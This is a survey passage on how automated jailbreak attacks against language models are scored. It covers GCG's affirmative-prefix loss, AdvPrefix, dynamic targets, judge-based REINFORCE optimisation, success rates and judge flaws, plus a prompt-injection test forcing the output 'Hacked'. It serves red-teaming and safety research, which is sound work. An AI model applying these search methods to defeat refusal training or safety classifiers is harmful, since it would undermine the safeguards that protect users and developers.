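# Target-specified and target-free objectives in automated red-teaming of language models

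## What an automated attack on a language model is told to achieve

Automated red-teaming uses a program to search for inputs that make a language model behave harmfully. It grew out of manual red-teaming, in which human testers write the inputs and the developer then trains the model, or adds filters, against whatever worked. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues for automation because manual testing scales poorly, since people cannot cover the range of unusual situations that a widely used model will meet. A program can try many thousands of prompts, but it needs a score to compare them. The rule that produces this score is the attack's objective. Some researchers reward the program for making the model likely to produce particular words, chosen before the search begins. Others reward any outcome that counts as harmful, whatever the wording.

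### Responses, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A chat program usually samples one of these responses, token by token, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt produces the same response each time.

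Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. This training shifts probability from responses that comply to responses that refuse, but it seldom shifts all of it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta. With one response per request, no request succeeded under any of their three measures. With a hundred responses per request, half of the requests succeeded under a strict measure and all of them under a lenient one.

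A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and an automated attack is a program that searches for one. The program starts from a prompt, changes it in various ways, scores each version, keeps the best and repeats. If the attackers have the model's weights, they can use gradients to estimate which token swaps are most likely to raise the score, as the 2023 suffix attack GCG does. Without the weights, they can have a second language model rewrite the prompt based on the first model's replies. Either kind of search can in principle use a target-specified or a target-free objective.

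### The two objectives

Write $y^*$ for the target string, the exact words or opening words that the attack tries to make the attacked model produce. A target-specified objective rewards the probability of that string:

$$\max_{x} \; P(y^* \mid x)$$

The commonest choice of $y^*$ is an affirmative prefix: "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A target-free objective fixes no wording. In its usual form it rewards the average score that a judge $J$ gives to the model's responses, where a judge is a classifier or language model that rates how harmful a response is, here from 0 to 1:

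$$\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,J(y, x)\,\big]$$

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives both objectives in essentially this form. If the judge is well calibrated, so that its score equals the probability that a response is harmful, the second expression is the probability that the prompt elicits a harmful response.

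A target string is in effect a very narrow judge. If $J$ gives 1 to every response beginning with $y^*$ and 0 to every other, its average score is $P(y^* \mid x)$. This score takes less computation than most judges' scores because the probability of a known string can be calculated directly from the model. It also has a gradient that a search can follow. To estimate another judge's average score, the program has to generate responses and pass them to the judge, and because the responses are discrete text, no gradient runs back through them to the prompt. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack*, identify this as the main difficulty in optimising a judge's score directly.

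A made-up example shows how far apart the two can fall. Suppose a search has found two prompts for the same harmful request.

| | Probability of the affirmative prefix | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Prompt B | 0.02 | 0.40 |

A scores thirty times as high as B under the string objective, so a search that keeps only the best prompt discards B. Under the outcome objective, B scores about thirteen times as high as A. The two objectives can rank the prompts differently because the prefix is only the start of a response. At most 0.03 of A's 0.60 can end in harm, so at least 95% of A's responses that open with the prefix turn out harmless. Harmful responses that open some other way account for at least 0.38 of B's 0.40.

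Both prompts are realistic. In a case like prompt A, Geisler and colleagues used GCG on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small model from Google, and found a suffix that gave the affirmative prefix a probability above 60%, but the model then completed its answer harmlessly. Prompt B is plausible because, as Huang and colleagues observe, responses from Llama 3 usually begin with "Here" and not with "Sure", so a search for "Sure, here is" puts effort into pushing the model towards an opening it would not normally use. Geisler and colleagues call the affirmative objective inconsistent, meaning that a better score need not make for a better attack, so even a perfect optimiser could end up with prompt A.

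### How much the attacker fixes

Between a single string and complete freedom there are several degrees of specification:

- An exact string. The model has to produce particular words, token for token. AdvBench, the test set that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, released with GCG, has 500 such strings, from 3 to 44 tokens long.
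- An opening phrase. The objective covers the first words and leaves the rest of the response alone. Zou and colleagues preferred this to a complete harmful answer for two reasons. A request has many suitable answers, some of them likelier than the one a researcher happens to write down, and a complete answer fits only one request, whereas they wanted a suffix that would work on many.
- A stated goal scored by a judge. The attacker describes in ordinary language what the response should accomplish, sometimes with a detailed rubric, and any wording that accomplishes it counts.
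- A general harm policy scored by a classifier. There is no particular goal. Whatever the classifier flags as toxic or dangerous earns the reward, on any subject.
- No output criterion. The objective does not examine the response at all and rewards something else, such as a change in the model's internal activations.

Exact strings and opening phrases make an objective target-specified; everything further down the list is target-free.

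*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes the attacker's goal in terms of the set of all unsafe outputs. Any output in the set would satisfy the attacker, but a common approach is to pick one and search for a prompt that produces it. If the target is an exact harmful string, a successful attack has made the model produce something harmful. The affirmative prefix does not quite fit this description, because "Sure, here is" followed by a restated request is not itself an unsafe output. An attacker who gets the model to begin with those dozen or so words still needs it to continue with harmful content.

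Whether an attack fixes the wording of the output is also separate from whether it fixes the request. Huang and colleagues call their attack "untargeted" because it maximises a judge's score without restricting the form of the response, yet each run starts from a harmful request drawn from a standard test set. Most target-free attacks also start from a given request, so they can find unexpected ways of obtaining a known harm but are poorly suited to finding a harm that nobody listed. In their exact-string experiments, Zou and colleagues instead fixed the wording of the output and supplied no request, letting the search write the entire prompt. Only an attack that leaves both open, such as one scored by a general harm policy, can choose its own subject. Coverage (how many distinct kinds of failure a set of attacks brings out) depends on that freedom as well as on freedom of wording.

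### Where "targeted" and "untargeted" come from

The usual terms, "targeted" and "untargeted", come from attacks on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) defines the problem as finding the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes the classifier give $x + r$ a chosen label $l$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls the result a targeted adversarial example, and an untargeted one is a similar image that receives any incorrect label. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) describes the difference by the number of acceptable labels, which is one for a targeted attack and includes every incorrect label for an untargeted attack. On ImageNet, a picture collection with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable labels.

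An attack on a classifier can aim for any wrong label, but this goal has no direct counterpart in free text. Every label other than the correct one is wrong, whereas a language model's response can differ from an acceptable one without being a failure. For example, two refusals in different words are different outputs, and both are acceptable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are around $10^{72}$ possible strings of sixteen tokens, most of them gibberish. An attack that rewarded any departure from the expected reply would mostly collect nonsense, so someone has to specify which departures are harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that there is no formal definition of harmful output, and that researchers who use another language model to judge harm make the definition circular.

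A second property of the image setting does not always carry over to language models. In image classification, every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, because the chosen label is a wrong label; the 2016 paper calls untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" for this reason. The same is true for language models when the target is an exact harmful string, but not when it is an affirmative prefix, because the model can output the prefix without producing anything harmful, as with prompt A.

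### Counting successes

Researchers measure the strength of an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack produces a response that counts as harmful. The requests mostly come from shared test sets. Besides its exact strings, AdvBench has 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, and any reasonable attempt to comply with one counts as a success for the attack. The set is repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of the 520 prompts they examined asked for bomb-making instructions, and Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 with the near-duplicates removed. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text-only and 110 include an image, and it uses trained classifiers to judge responses to most of them.

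*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that ASR, despite its name, usually measures the share of goals an attack achieves, not the share of attempts that succeed. ASR therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts per goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Prompt A, which has a 3% chance of producing a harmful answer, would succeed at least once in a hundred attempts about 95% of the time. Prompt B would almost always succeed at least once, so the two prompts would have similar ASRs.

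Some published comparisons have mixed success rates based on a single response with rates based on the best of many. In one described by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rival method scored 0.89 against 0.31 for GCG, but the rival could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG had only one. When they repeated plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times at a high temperature, the attack success rate was 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 0.88 on that model, with a somewhat different judge.

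The choice of judge can matter more still. The crudest is keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no stock phrase of refusal. Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden prompts with a scoring method, because a response can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker. A language model decides whether the response refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

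$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Under the StrongREJECT criteria, a refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that is neither specific nor convincing. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic had a mean attack success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, but 2.7% when a language model applied these criteria. They read 50 of the final responses from one attacked model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

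The evidence on how far to trust the better judges is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that, on 1,361 responses labelled by people, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own rubric overstated it by only 0.01. In contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four widely used judges did on average only slightly better than chance, based on 6,642 human labels of outputs from several attacks and attacked models. The labellers saw only responses that an automated judge had already scored as harmful, so the result applies to hard cases rather than to responses in general, but these are the responses that a search for high scores will collect.

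The weak point of a target-free objective is that the judge may make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. Suppose it wrongly flags half of the harmless replies to prompt A and makes no mistakes on prompt B. Then A scores $0.03 + 0.5 \times 0.97$, or about 0.52, against B's 0.40, and the search settles on A even though B produces more real failures. Researchers call it reward hacking when a search scores well on its objective without producing the failure the objective was meant to find. Uneven errors also distort comparisons between attacked models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate of 0.50, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistake on each, the expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46.

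### Training on what the attack finds

Developers also use successful attacks for adversarial training, which means training a model to behave safely on inputs, or internal states, that an attack has produced. The idea is as old as the attacks on image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) credits earlier work with showing that such training could regularise a classifier, that is, help it generalise, though generating the examples took too much computation to be practical at the time. Computation is still an obstacle with language models. Some researchers train on a fixed collection of harmful prompts, some rerun the attack at intervals as the model changes, and some use latent adversarial training, in which the attack alters the model's internal activations instead of its prompt. Whichever method they use, they also have to check that the model remains useful,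 because, as Rando and colleagues note, a model that refuses every request is trivially safe.

When an attack is used to train a model, the attack's objective determines which failures the model learns from. Geisler and colleagues expect developers of future models to prioritize removing the responses that the affirmative objective rewards, because that objective is so popular. A model trained that way might stop saying "Sure, here is" to harmful requests while still answering some of them in other words.

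## Attacks that reward a fixed opening phrase

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is the standard example of an attack with a target-specified objective. It adds a suffix of extra tokens to the harmful request and searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to open its response with an affirmative prefix. Many later attacks changed the search but kept the objective. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), for example, proposes a different search method but still scores each suffix by the probability of an affirmative prefix.

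### How GCG searches

GCG minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the target string's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log P(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{t-1})$$

The loss is zero when the model produces the string with probability 1, and it grows as the string becomes less likely. A probability of 60% gives a loss of about 0.51, and 1% gives about 4.6. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising $P(y^* \mid x)$.

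A suffix consists of whole tokens, so the program cannot adjust it by small amounts. With 20 tokens in the suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to change a single token, too many to test at every step. For each position, GCG uses gradients to estimate, by linear approximation, how each possible replacement would change the loss, and it keeps the 256 most promising. It then draws 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt to get the exact loss, and adopts the one with the lowest loss. In the main experiments, Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps.

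To find one suffix that works on many requests, the program sums the losses for all the requests, each of which has its own target string. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative prefix because they expected the first words of a response to determine the rest. In ordinary text, a refusal seldom follows "Sure, here is how to". They describe the model as entering a "mode" in which it produces the harmful content. Some evidence for this came from prefilling, in which an attacker with control of the model writes the first words of the response and lets the model continue. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces GCG's objective to the observation that prefilling with an affirmative phrase often produces a jailbreak.

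The phrase also has to be long enough. If the attack rewarded only the word "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead. The model would then say "Sure" and tell the joke. Zou and colleagues therefore made the target string restate the request.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues ran two tests on the open-weight models Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. One test used AdvBench's exact strings, and the other used its harmful requests. Checking for an exact string required no interpretation, but deciding what counted as a reasonable attempt to comply with a request could take human judgment.

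| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 88% | 57% |
| Harmful request, with a suffix made for it | 99% | 56% |
| 25 harmful requests sharing one suffix | 100% | 88% |
| 100 new requests with that same suffix | 98% | 84% |

The search method made a large difference. AutoPrompt, an earlier algorithm that tries replacements at only one position per step, produced 25% of the exact strings on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, produced none on either model.

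On Llama-2, a suffix shared among 25 requests did much better than suffixes made for single requests. If the loss were a good guide to success, the single-request suffixes should have done better, since the loss should be easier to lower for one request than for many. The two tests used different numbers of requests and different amounts of computation, so they are only roughly comparable. But a suffix that must work on many requests cannot depend on a trick that brings out one particular phrase, and this may have pushed the search towards suffixes that weakened refusal more generally.

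Zou and colleagues also tested suffixes developed on open models against commercial ones. They used 388 requests and counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude 1, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Simply asking the model to start with "Sure, here's" worked 5.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13.1% on GPT-4 and never on the other three. All these models are now several generations old.

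During the search for one of these suffixes, the loss fell steeply and then levelled off, while the success rate on the commercial models rose and then declined. Zou and colleagues attributed the decline to the suffix overfitting to the open models. This was an early sign that a lower loss did not always mean a better attack.

### Two faults in the objective

*Snare* (2026) calls the loss on the target string a proxy for the real goal of a jailbreak. How the proxy can fail is easiest to see by splitting up the probability of a harmful response:

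$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = P(y^* \mid x)\, P(\text{harm} \mid x, y^*) + P(\text{harm, without } y^* \mid x)$$

GCG maximizes only $P(y^* \mid x)$, so it would rank the made-up prompt A above prompt B, although B did far more harm. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) call the objective misspecified, because a response can open with the prefix and still be harmless. They also call it overconstrained, because it requires a rigid opening that many models would not naturally use, which makes the loss hard to lower.

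Their evidence is 800 responses that they obtained with GCG and labelled by hand. They attacked Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 50 especially harmful requests from AdvBench. They counted a response as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. By this standard, which is stricter than the one in the 2023 tests, about 90% of the attacks on each model failed.

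When the attacks failed, Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused. It often began with the target prefix and then gave an answer that was incomplete or, as Zhu and colleagues put it, unfaithful. An incomplete answer might stop after the prefix or follow it with a disclaimer, and an unfaithful one might treat the request as a joke or move it into a video game. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks with a lower final loss had fewer refusals but more incomplete or unfaithful answers, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

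These results could still have occurred because the search did not lower the loss far enough. To rule this out, Zhu and colleagues used prefilling. They wrote "Sure, here is" and the restated request into the start of the response, which brings the loss to zero, the lowest any search could reach. The models no longer refused outright, but they still often gave incomplete or unfaithful answers. The success rate was therefore not much higher than with GCG, which means that a better search algorithm would not have solved the problem.

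*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an extreme form of the same fault. The experiment used GCG to find a single suffix for 25 harmful requests. On two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the suffix produced compliant answers, but about subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. The mean StrongREJECT scores were 0.049 and 0.026 on the same requests used in the search. The same method scored 0.286 on Llama-3.1-8B. Zou and colleagues had foreseen this kind of failure when they decided against using just "Sure" as the target.

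Misspecification is easy to miss because weak judges make the same mistake as the objective. On Gemma-2, the success rate was around 10% according to human labels, but as high as nearly 40% according to existing automated judges. These judges recognized outright refusals but mistook incomplete and unfaithful answers for successes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' designers worked from older models' responses, most of which were either plain refusals or truly harmful.

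The second fault makes the search harder than necessary. Llama-3 usually starts with "Here", so Zhu and colleagues removed "Sure" from the target strings and ran GCG again. The final losses were lower, and the success rates stayed the same or rose slightly. The small gain makes sense because the new string was easier to produce but did not make a harmful continuation more likely.

### Better target strings

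Several groups kept the target string and tried to remove these faults. Zhu and colleagues' procedure, AdvPrefix, chooses a different string for each request and each attacked model. They collect candidate strings from the openings of answers by "uncensored" models, which have been trained to stop refusing harmful requests. They use the attacked model's probabilities to guide the wording toward openings that model is likely to produce.

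Each candidate then gets two scores. For the first, the program prefills the attacked model's response with the candidate, generates 25 continuations, and has a judge decide what share $a$ of them is harmful. This is an estimate of $P(\text{harm} \mid x, y^*)$, the factor that GCG ignores. The second score is the log-probability of the candidate before the search has started, which indicates how easy it will be to bring out. The program ranks the candidates by

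$$20 \log a + \log P(y^* \mid x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the starting prompt. The two scores often conflict, since longer openings tend to lead to more harmful answers but are less likely to begin with. The weight of 20 strongly favours the first: halving $a$ costs a candidate as much as becoming about a million times less probable.

GCG runs the same search but maximises the probability of the new string instead of "Sure, here is", or the combined probability of several strings. The table gives success rates with a single string, for a 20-token suffix and for a 40-token prompt generated entirely by the search.

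| Attacked model | Suffix: "Sure, here is" | Suffix: AdvPrefix | Whole prompt: "Sure, here is" | Whole prompt: AdvPrefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8% | 54.6% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

On Llama-3 and Gemma-2, letting GCG write the whole prompt barely helped or even hurt when the target was "Sure, here is", but it helped when the target was an AdvPrefix string. Doubling the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens had much the same effect. The success rate on the three newer models stayed between 9% and 17% with "Sure, here is" but rose to between 51% and 70% with a single AdvPrefix string. A stronger search is useful only if the target string leads to a harmful answer. Using four AdvPrefix strings instead of one raised the rate on Llama-3.1 from 45% to 60%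 with the 20-token suffix, but made little difference on the other models.

Some misspecification remained with the new strings. With the 20-token suffix, 35% of Gemma-2's responses were still unfaithful, down from 68%. On Llama-3.1, unfaithful responses rose from 18% to 33% as refusals fell from 48% to 18%. Some attacks that the model would previously have refused now produced a poor answer.

Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to choose the strings and to measure success, so the strings might simply have suited that judge. When they repeated the evaluation of the whole-prompt attacks with three other judges, they found similar gains. With StrongREJECT as the judge, for example, success on Llama-3 rose from 14.5% to 84.2%. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *AdvPrefix* concludes that current safety training does not generalise to new prefixes. Zhu and colleagues reason that developers cannot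 easily get harmful responses out of an already safe model, so developers have to write harmful openings for training themselves, and the model may learn to handle only those.

AdvPrefix needs a judge, so it loses one advantage of using a target string. But it uses the judge before the search starts, not at every step, and the search can still follow gradients. Geisler and colleagues later used a judge during the search and dropped the target string.

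Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, object that AdvPrefix still fixes its strings in advance. As the suffix changes, so do the responses that the model is likely to give, and a string that was a good choice at the start may no longer be one. In an earlier form of their method, called Dynamic Target Attack, the program keeps replacing the target string with something the model has just produced:

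1. It samples 30 responses to the current prompt, at a high temperature so that they vary.
2. It picks the most harmful response and takes the first 20 tokens as the new target string.
3. It adjusts the suffix for ten steps to make that string more likely.
4. It samples again from the changed prompt, for up to 20 rounds, and stops early if a response scores above 0.9 for harmfulness.

Each string comes from the model's own responses, so it is already fairly likely, whereas "Sure, here is" can be extremely unlikely from a model with safety training. On 100 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, the new method had an average success rate of 82.4% across five open-weight models, compared with 63.8% for AdvPrefix and 34.4% for GCG. It took 3.7 hours for 100 requests, compared with 23.7 for AdvPrefix and 53.6 for GCG, each with its recommended settings.

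It is less clear how much of this comes from choosing the most harmful sample. On AdvBench, the attack still succeeded against Llama-3 90% of the time when it sampled one response per round, with nothing to choose from. The best rate, with 30 samples, was about 94%. Changing the target often may matter more than the selection. The attack also checks the model's responses as it runs and stops when one is harmful enough, which gives it many chances at each request.

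The success rates also depended heavily on the judge. For attacks on Google's Gemma-7B using HarmBench requests, GPT-4 counted 88% as successes, a classifier called GPTFuzzer counted 62%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 counted 44%.

In the later version of the method, the program also lengthens the suffix or samples more responses when it gets stuck. It chooses targets by a score that combines harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal. Xiu and colleagues report that it succeeded on every request with all 40 open-weight models they tried, from 12 families. However, they measured success with a score made up of nearly the same five qualities, so the test closely matched what the search selected for. The earlier results are lower but more informative, because they came from three outside judges.

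Yang, Zhang and colleagues took a third approach in *Guiding not Forcing* (ACL 2025), which identified two requirements in GCG's loss that a jailbreak does not need. The first, the response pattern constraint, is that the model must use an opening it would not choose by itself. GCG never tells the model about this opening, so they state it in the prompt as an instruction, which gives the model a reason to use it. The second, the token tail constraint, comes from scoring every token of the string. A model may write the word "Step" in bold or add an adjective, which raises the loss even though the answer is just as harmful. They therefore score only the first tokens, and found that two were enough.

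This seems to go against the advice of Zou and colleagues, who feared that searching with a very short target could take the model off topic. Here the instruction in the prompt contains the full opening, including the restated request, which keeps the model on topic. Neither the instruction nor the search is likely to be enough alone. In 2023, only asking the commercial models to begin with "Sure, here's" had little effect.

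Yang and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. For each version, they used 20 requests from HarmBench to find a single 100-token addition to the prompt. They then tried that addition on 200 requests, both on the model they had used for the search and on seven others. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Version of the loss | Llama-3 8B (used for the search) | Seven other models | Llama-2 7B (used for the search) | Seven other models |
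|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, both constraints | 31.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% | 20.5% |
| Only the tail constraint removed | 25.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Only the pattern constraint removed | 51.0% | 44.8% | 81.7% | 49.3% |
| Both removed | 85.2% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 49.9% |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model how to begin its response. Scoring fewer tokens did not help without that instruction, and even with it made a clear difference only on Llama-3, which tends strongly toward particular formatting. The standard deviation between runs on Llama-3 also fell from 27.6 percentage points to 0.3. The GCG baseline already used "Here is" for Llama-3, so the gain on that model does not come from correcting the mismatch over "Sure".

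The improvement on other models was uneven. Prompts found on Llama-3 succeeded close to 88% of the time on Qwen2 and Vicuna, but 13.5% of the time on GPT-4 and 10.7% on Gemma. These absolute rates may be somewhat high because Yang and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier, one of the judges that Zhu and colleagues had found to accept too many incomplete and unfaithful answers.

The three repairs all make the attack less dependent on a fixed phrase. Zhu and colleagues fit the phrase to the model before the search, Xiu and colleagues keep refitting it during the search, and Yang and colleagues reduce it to two tokens and an instruction. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) also reduces this dependence, by matching the meaning of a response instead of its tokens.

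### The case for exact strings

Neither fault applies when the target is a complete harmful string and the attacker needs that exact wording. To check for success, the program only has to compare the model's output with the target, which avoids the disagreements between judges that complicate the results above.

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) used such strings, the 574 harmful strings from AdvBench, to test an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a commercial model that continues a given text and whose weights they did not have. Their program keeps a list of the best prompts so far and makes thousands of one-token changes to the best of them. A small local model, Mistral 7B, estimates which changes are promising, and the program sends only the top 32 to OpenAI's model for an exact score. An attack succeeds if GPT-3.5 produces the string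 exactly under greedy decoding.

The success rate was 79.6% with at most 10 cents of queries per string and 86.0% with 20 cents. It was 97.9% for strings no longer than the 20-token prompt and much lower for longer ones. When Hayase and colleagues doubled the prompt length and the budget for the 39 longer strings that had failed, all 39 succeeded. The attack depends on working out the probability of any chosen token, and changes to OpenAI's interface in 2024 made this considerably more expensive.

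Other attacks did very badly on the same task. Hayase and colleagues optimised prompts with GCG on one open model and tried them on another, and none produced the required string, even when both models belonged to the Vicuna family. An attack can also be effective at getting a model to comply with requests but have almost no control over its exact words, as with AutoDAN, which produced one string out of 574 in one of its two modes and none in the other.

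Hayase and colleagues started their search from a prompt filled with copies of the target string. In 28% of cases the model simply continued the repetition, so no search was needed. When they started from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings. This points to a weakness of the test, since a model that repeats text from its own prompt gives the attacker no new information. An exact-string attack of this kind is therefore a poor way to test whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, because the attacker has to know the answer already.

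The test makes more sense when the exact wording causes the harm. Hayase and colleagues give the example of a malicious plugin call. If a model can send emails or make payments, a short command in the right format may be enough to trigger an action, while a paraphrase would do nothing. The action is just as harmful even though the attacker wrote the command first.

Exact target strings are also useful for developing attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent to write them. The agent was given the code and results of 33 earlier methods, then repeatedly proposed a new method, tested it, and used the result to propose the next. Each target string was a sequence of ten random tokens, and an algorithm's score was its average loss on these strings. Random tokens have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so the score reflects only how well the algorithm searches. After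 82 versions, the agent had reached a loss about a tenth of the best that a standard tuning program could get from the existing methods.

The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing for someone else. The attack had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, output the word "Hacked". The best new algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, although the agent had never worked with this model or task. A fixed string is useful in this kind of automated research because it removes the need for a judge, whose blind spots an agent could find while trying a hundred algorithms. A person could still step in if the agent found another way to game the score.

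A further argument for fixing the output is that some outputs are so bad that a model must never produce them, and that a developer should test for those in particular. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atoxia*, a paper from the NAACL conference, make this argument. They trained a language model to attack others. Given a harmful answer, it writes a question and the opening of a reply, and its reward is the log-probability that the attacked model will then produce the given answer:

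$$r = \log P(y^* \mid x, y_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $y_{\text{pre}}$ is the opening the attacker supplies. For part of the work, the harmful answers came from a public collection of conversations. With ten attempts per answer, the attack success rate on Llama-3 8B rose from 70.1% before the training to 90.5% after it. On Mistral 7B, the training lowered the success rate from 81.6% to 73.5%.

These figures do not show whether the attacks produced the outputs that must never appear. Du and colleagues rewarded the attacks for producing a specific answer but asked GPT-4o only whether each response was toxic, so a different toxic answer also counted as a success. In their other experiments, which used AdvBench, their examples of "toxic answers" are affirmative prefixes of the kind GCG uses, and the main measure was keyword matching.

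Hayase and colleagues did check for the exact output and found that a determined search can usually get a short string out of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. It is harder to conclude from a failed search that a model will not produce forbidden content, because a better search might still produce the string, and the model might express the same content in words that nobody tested. The second possibility does not matter for a command that works only in one exact form, but it matters more than the first for dangerous instructions, which can take many forms.

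## The same attack with a judge in place of the phrase

AdvPrefix and the other repairs improve the target string. Geisler and colleagues replaced the string with a judge and left GCG's search almost unchanged. Both versions of the attack use the same suffix length and the same number of steps and swaps. The new version compares swaps by generating responses from the attacked model and having the judge rate them. Most comparisons between objectives isolate the objective's effect less well, because a new objective usually comes with a new search algorithm.

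In the Gemma 1.1 7B example, optimizing for a likely prefix had produced a harmless answer. When GCG optimized for the judge's ratings instead, it found a suffix that made the same model answer harmfully.

### Deriving the estimator

Write $J(y)$ for the judge's score of a response $y$. Geisler and colleagues show the judge the original request without the suffix, so the score of a given response stays the same when the suffix changes. The quantity to maximise is still the judge's average score, which is a sum over responses:

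$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}[J(y)] = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, J(y)$$

To find promising swaps, GCG needs the gradient of this quantity with respect to the tokens of the prompt. Only the probabilities depend on the prompt, so

$$\nabla V(x) = \sum_y J(y)\, \nabla P(y \mid x)$$

No program can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible response. REINFORCE, a method that Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning, turns it into an average that a program can estimate from samples. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, so $P\, \nabla \log P$ can take the place of $\nabla P$:

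$$\nabla V(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, J(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[J(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x)\big]$$

The program can now generate a few responses, have the judge score them, and compute the gradient of each response's log-probability. GCG already computes this gradient for its target string. The judge supplies only a number, so no gradient has to pass back through the judge or the generated text.

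An estimate from a handful of responses is noisy. If all the scores are positive, for instance, the estimate favours making every sampled response more likely, including the poor ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from each score. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y P(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

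The argument requires that the baseline for a response does not depend on that response. Geisler and colleagues therefore use a leave-one-out baseline, which is the average score of the other responses in the sample. With $K$ responses, each one gets the weight

$$w_i = J(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} J(y_j)$$

and, apart from a constant factor, the gradient estimate is $\sum_i w_i\, \nabla \log P(y_i \mid x)$. The corresponding loss, which the program uses to rank candidate prompts, is

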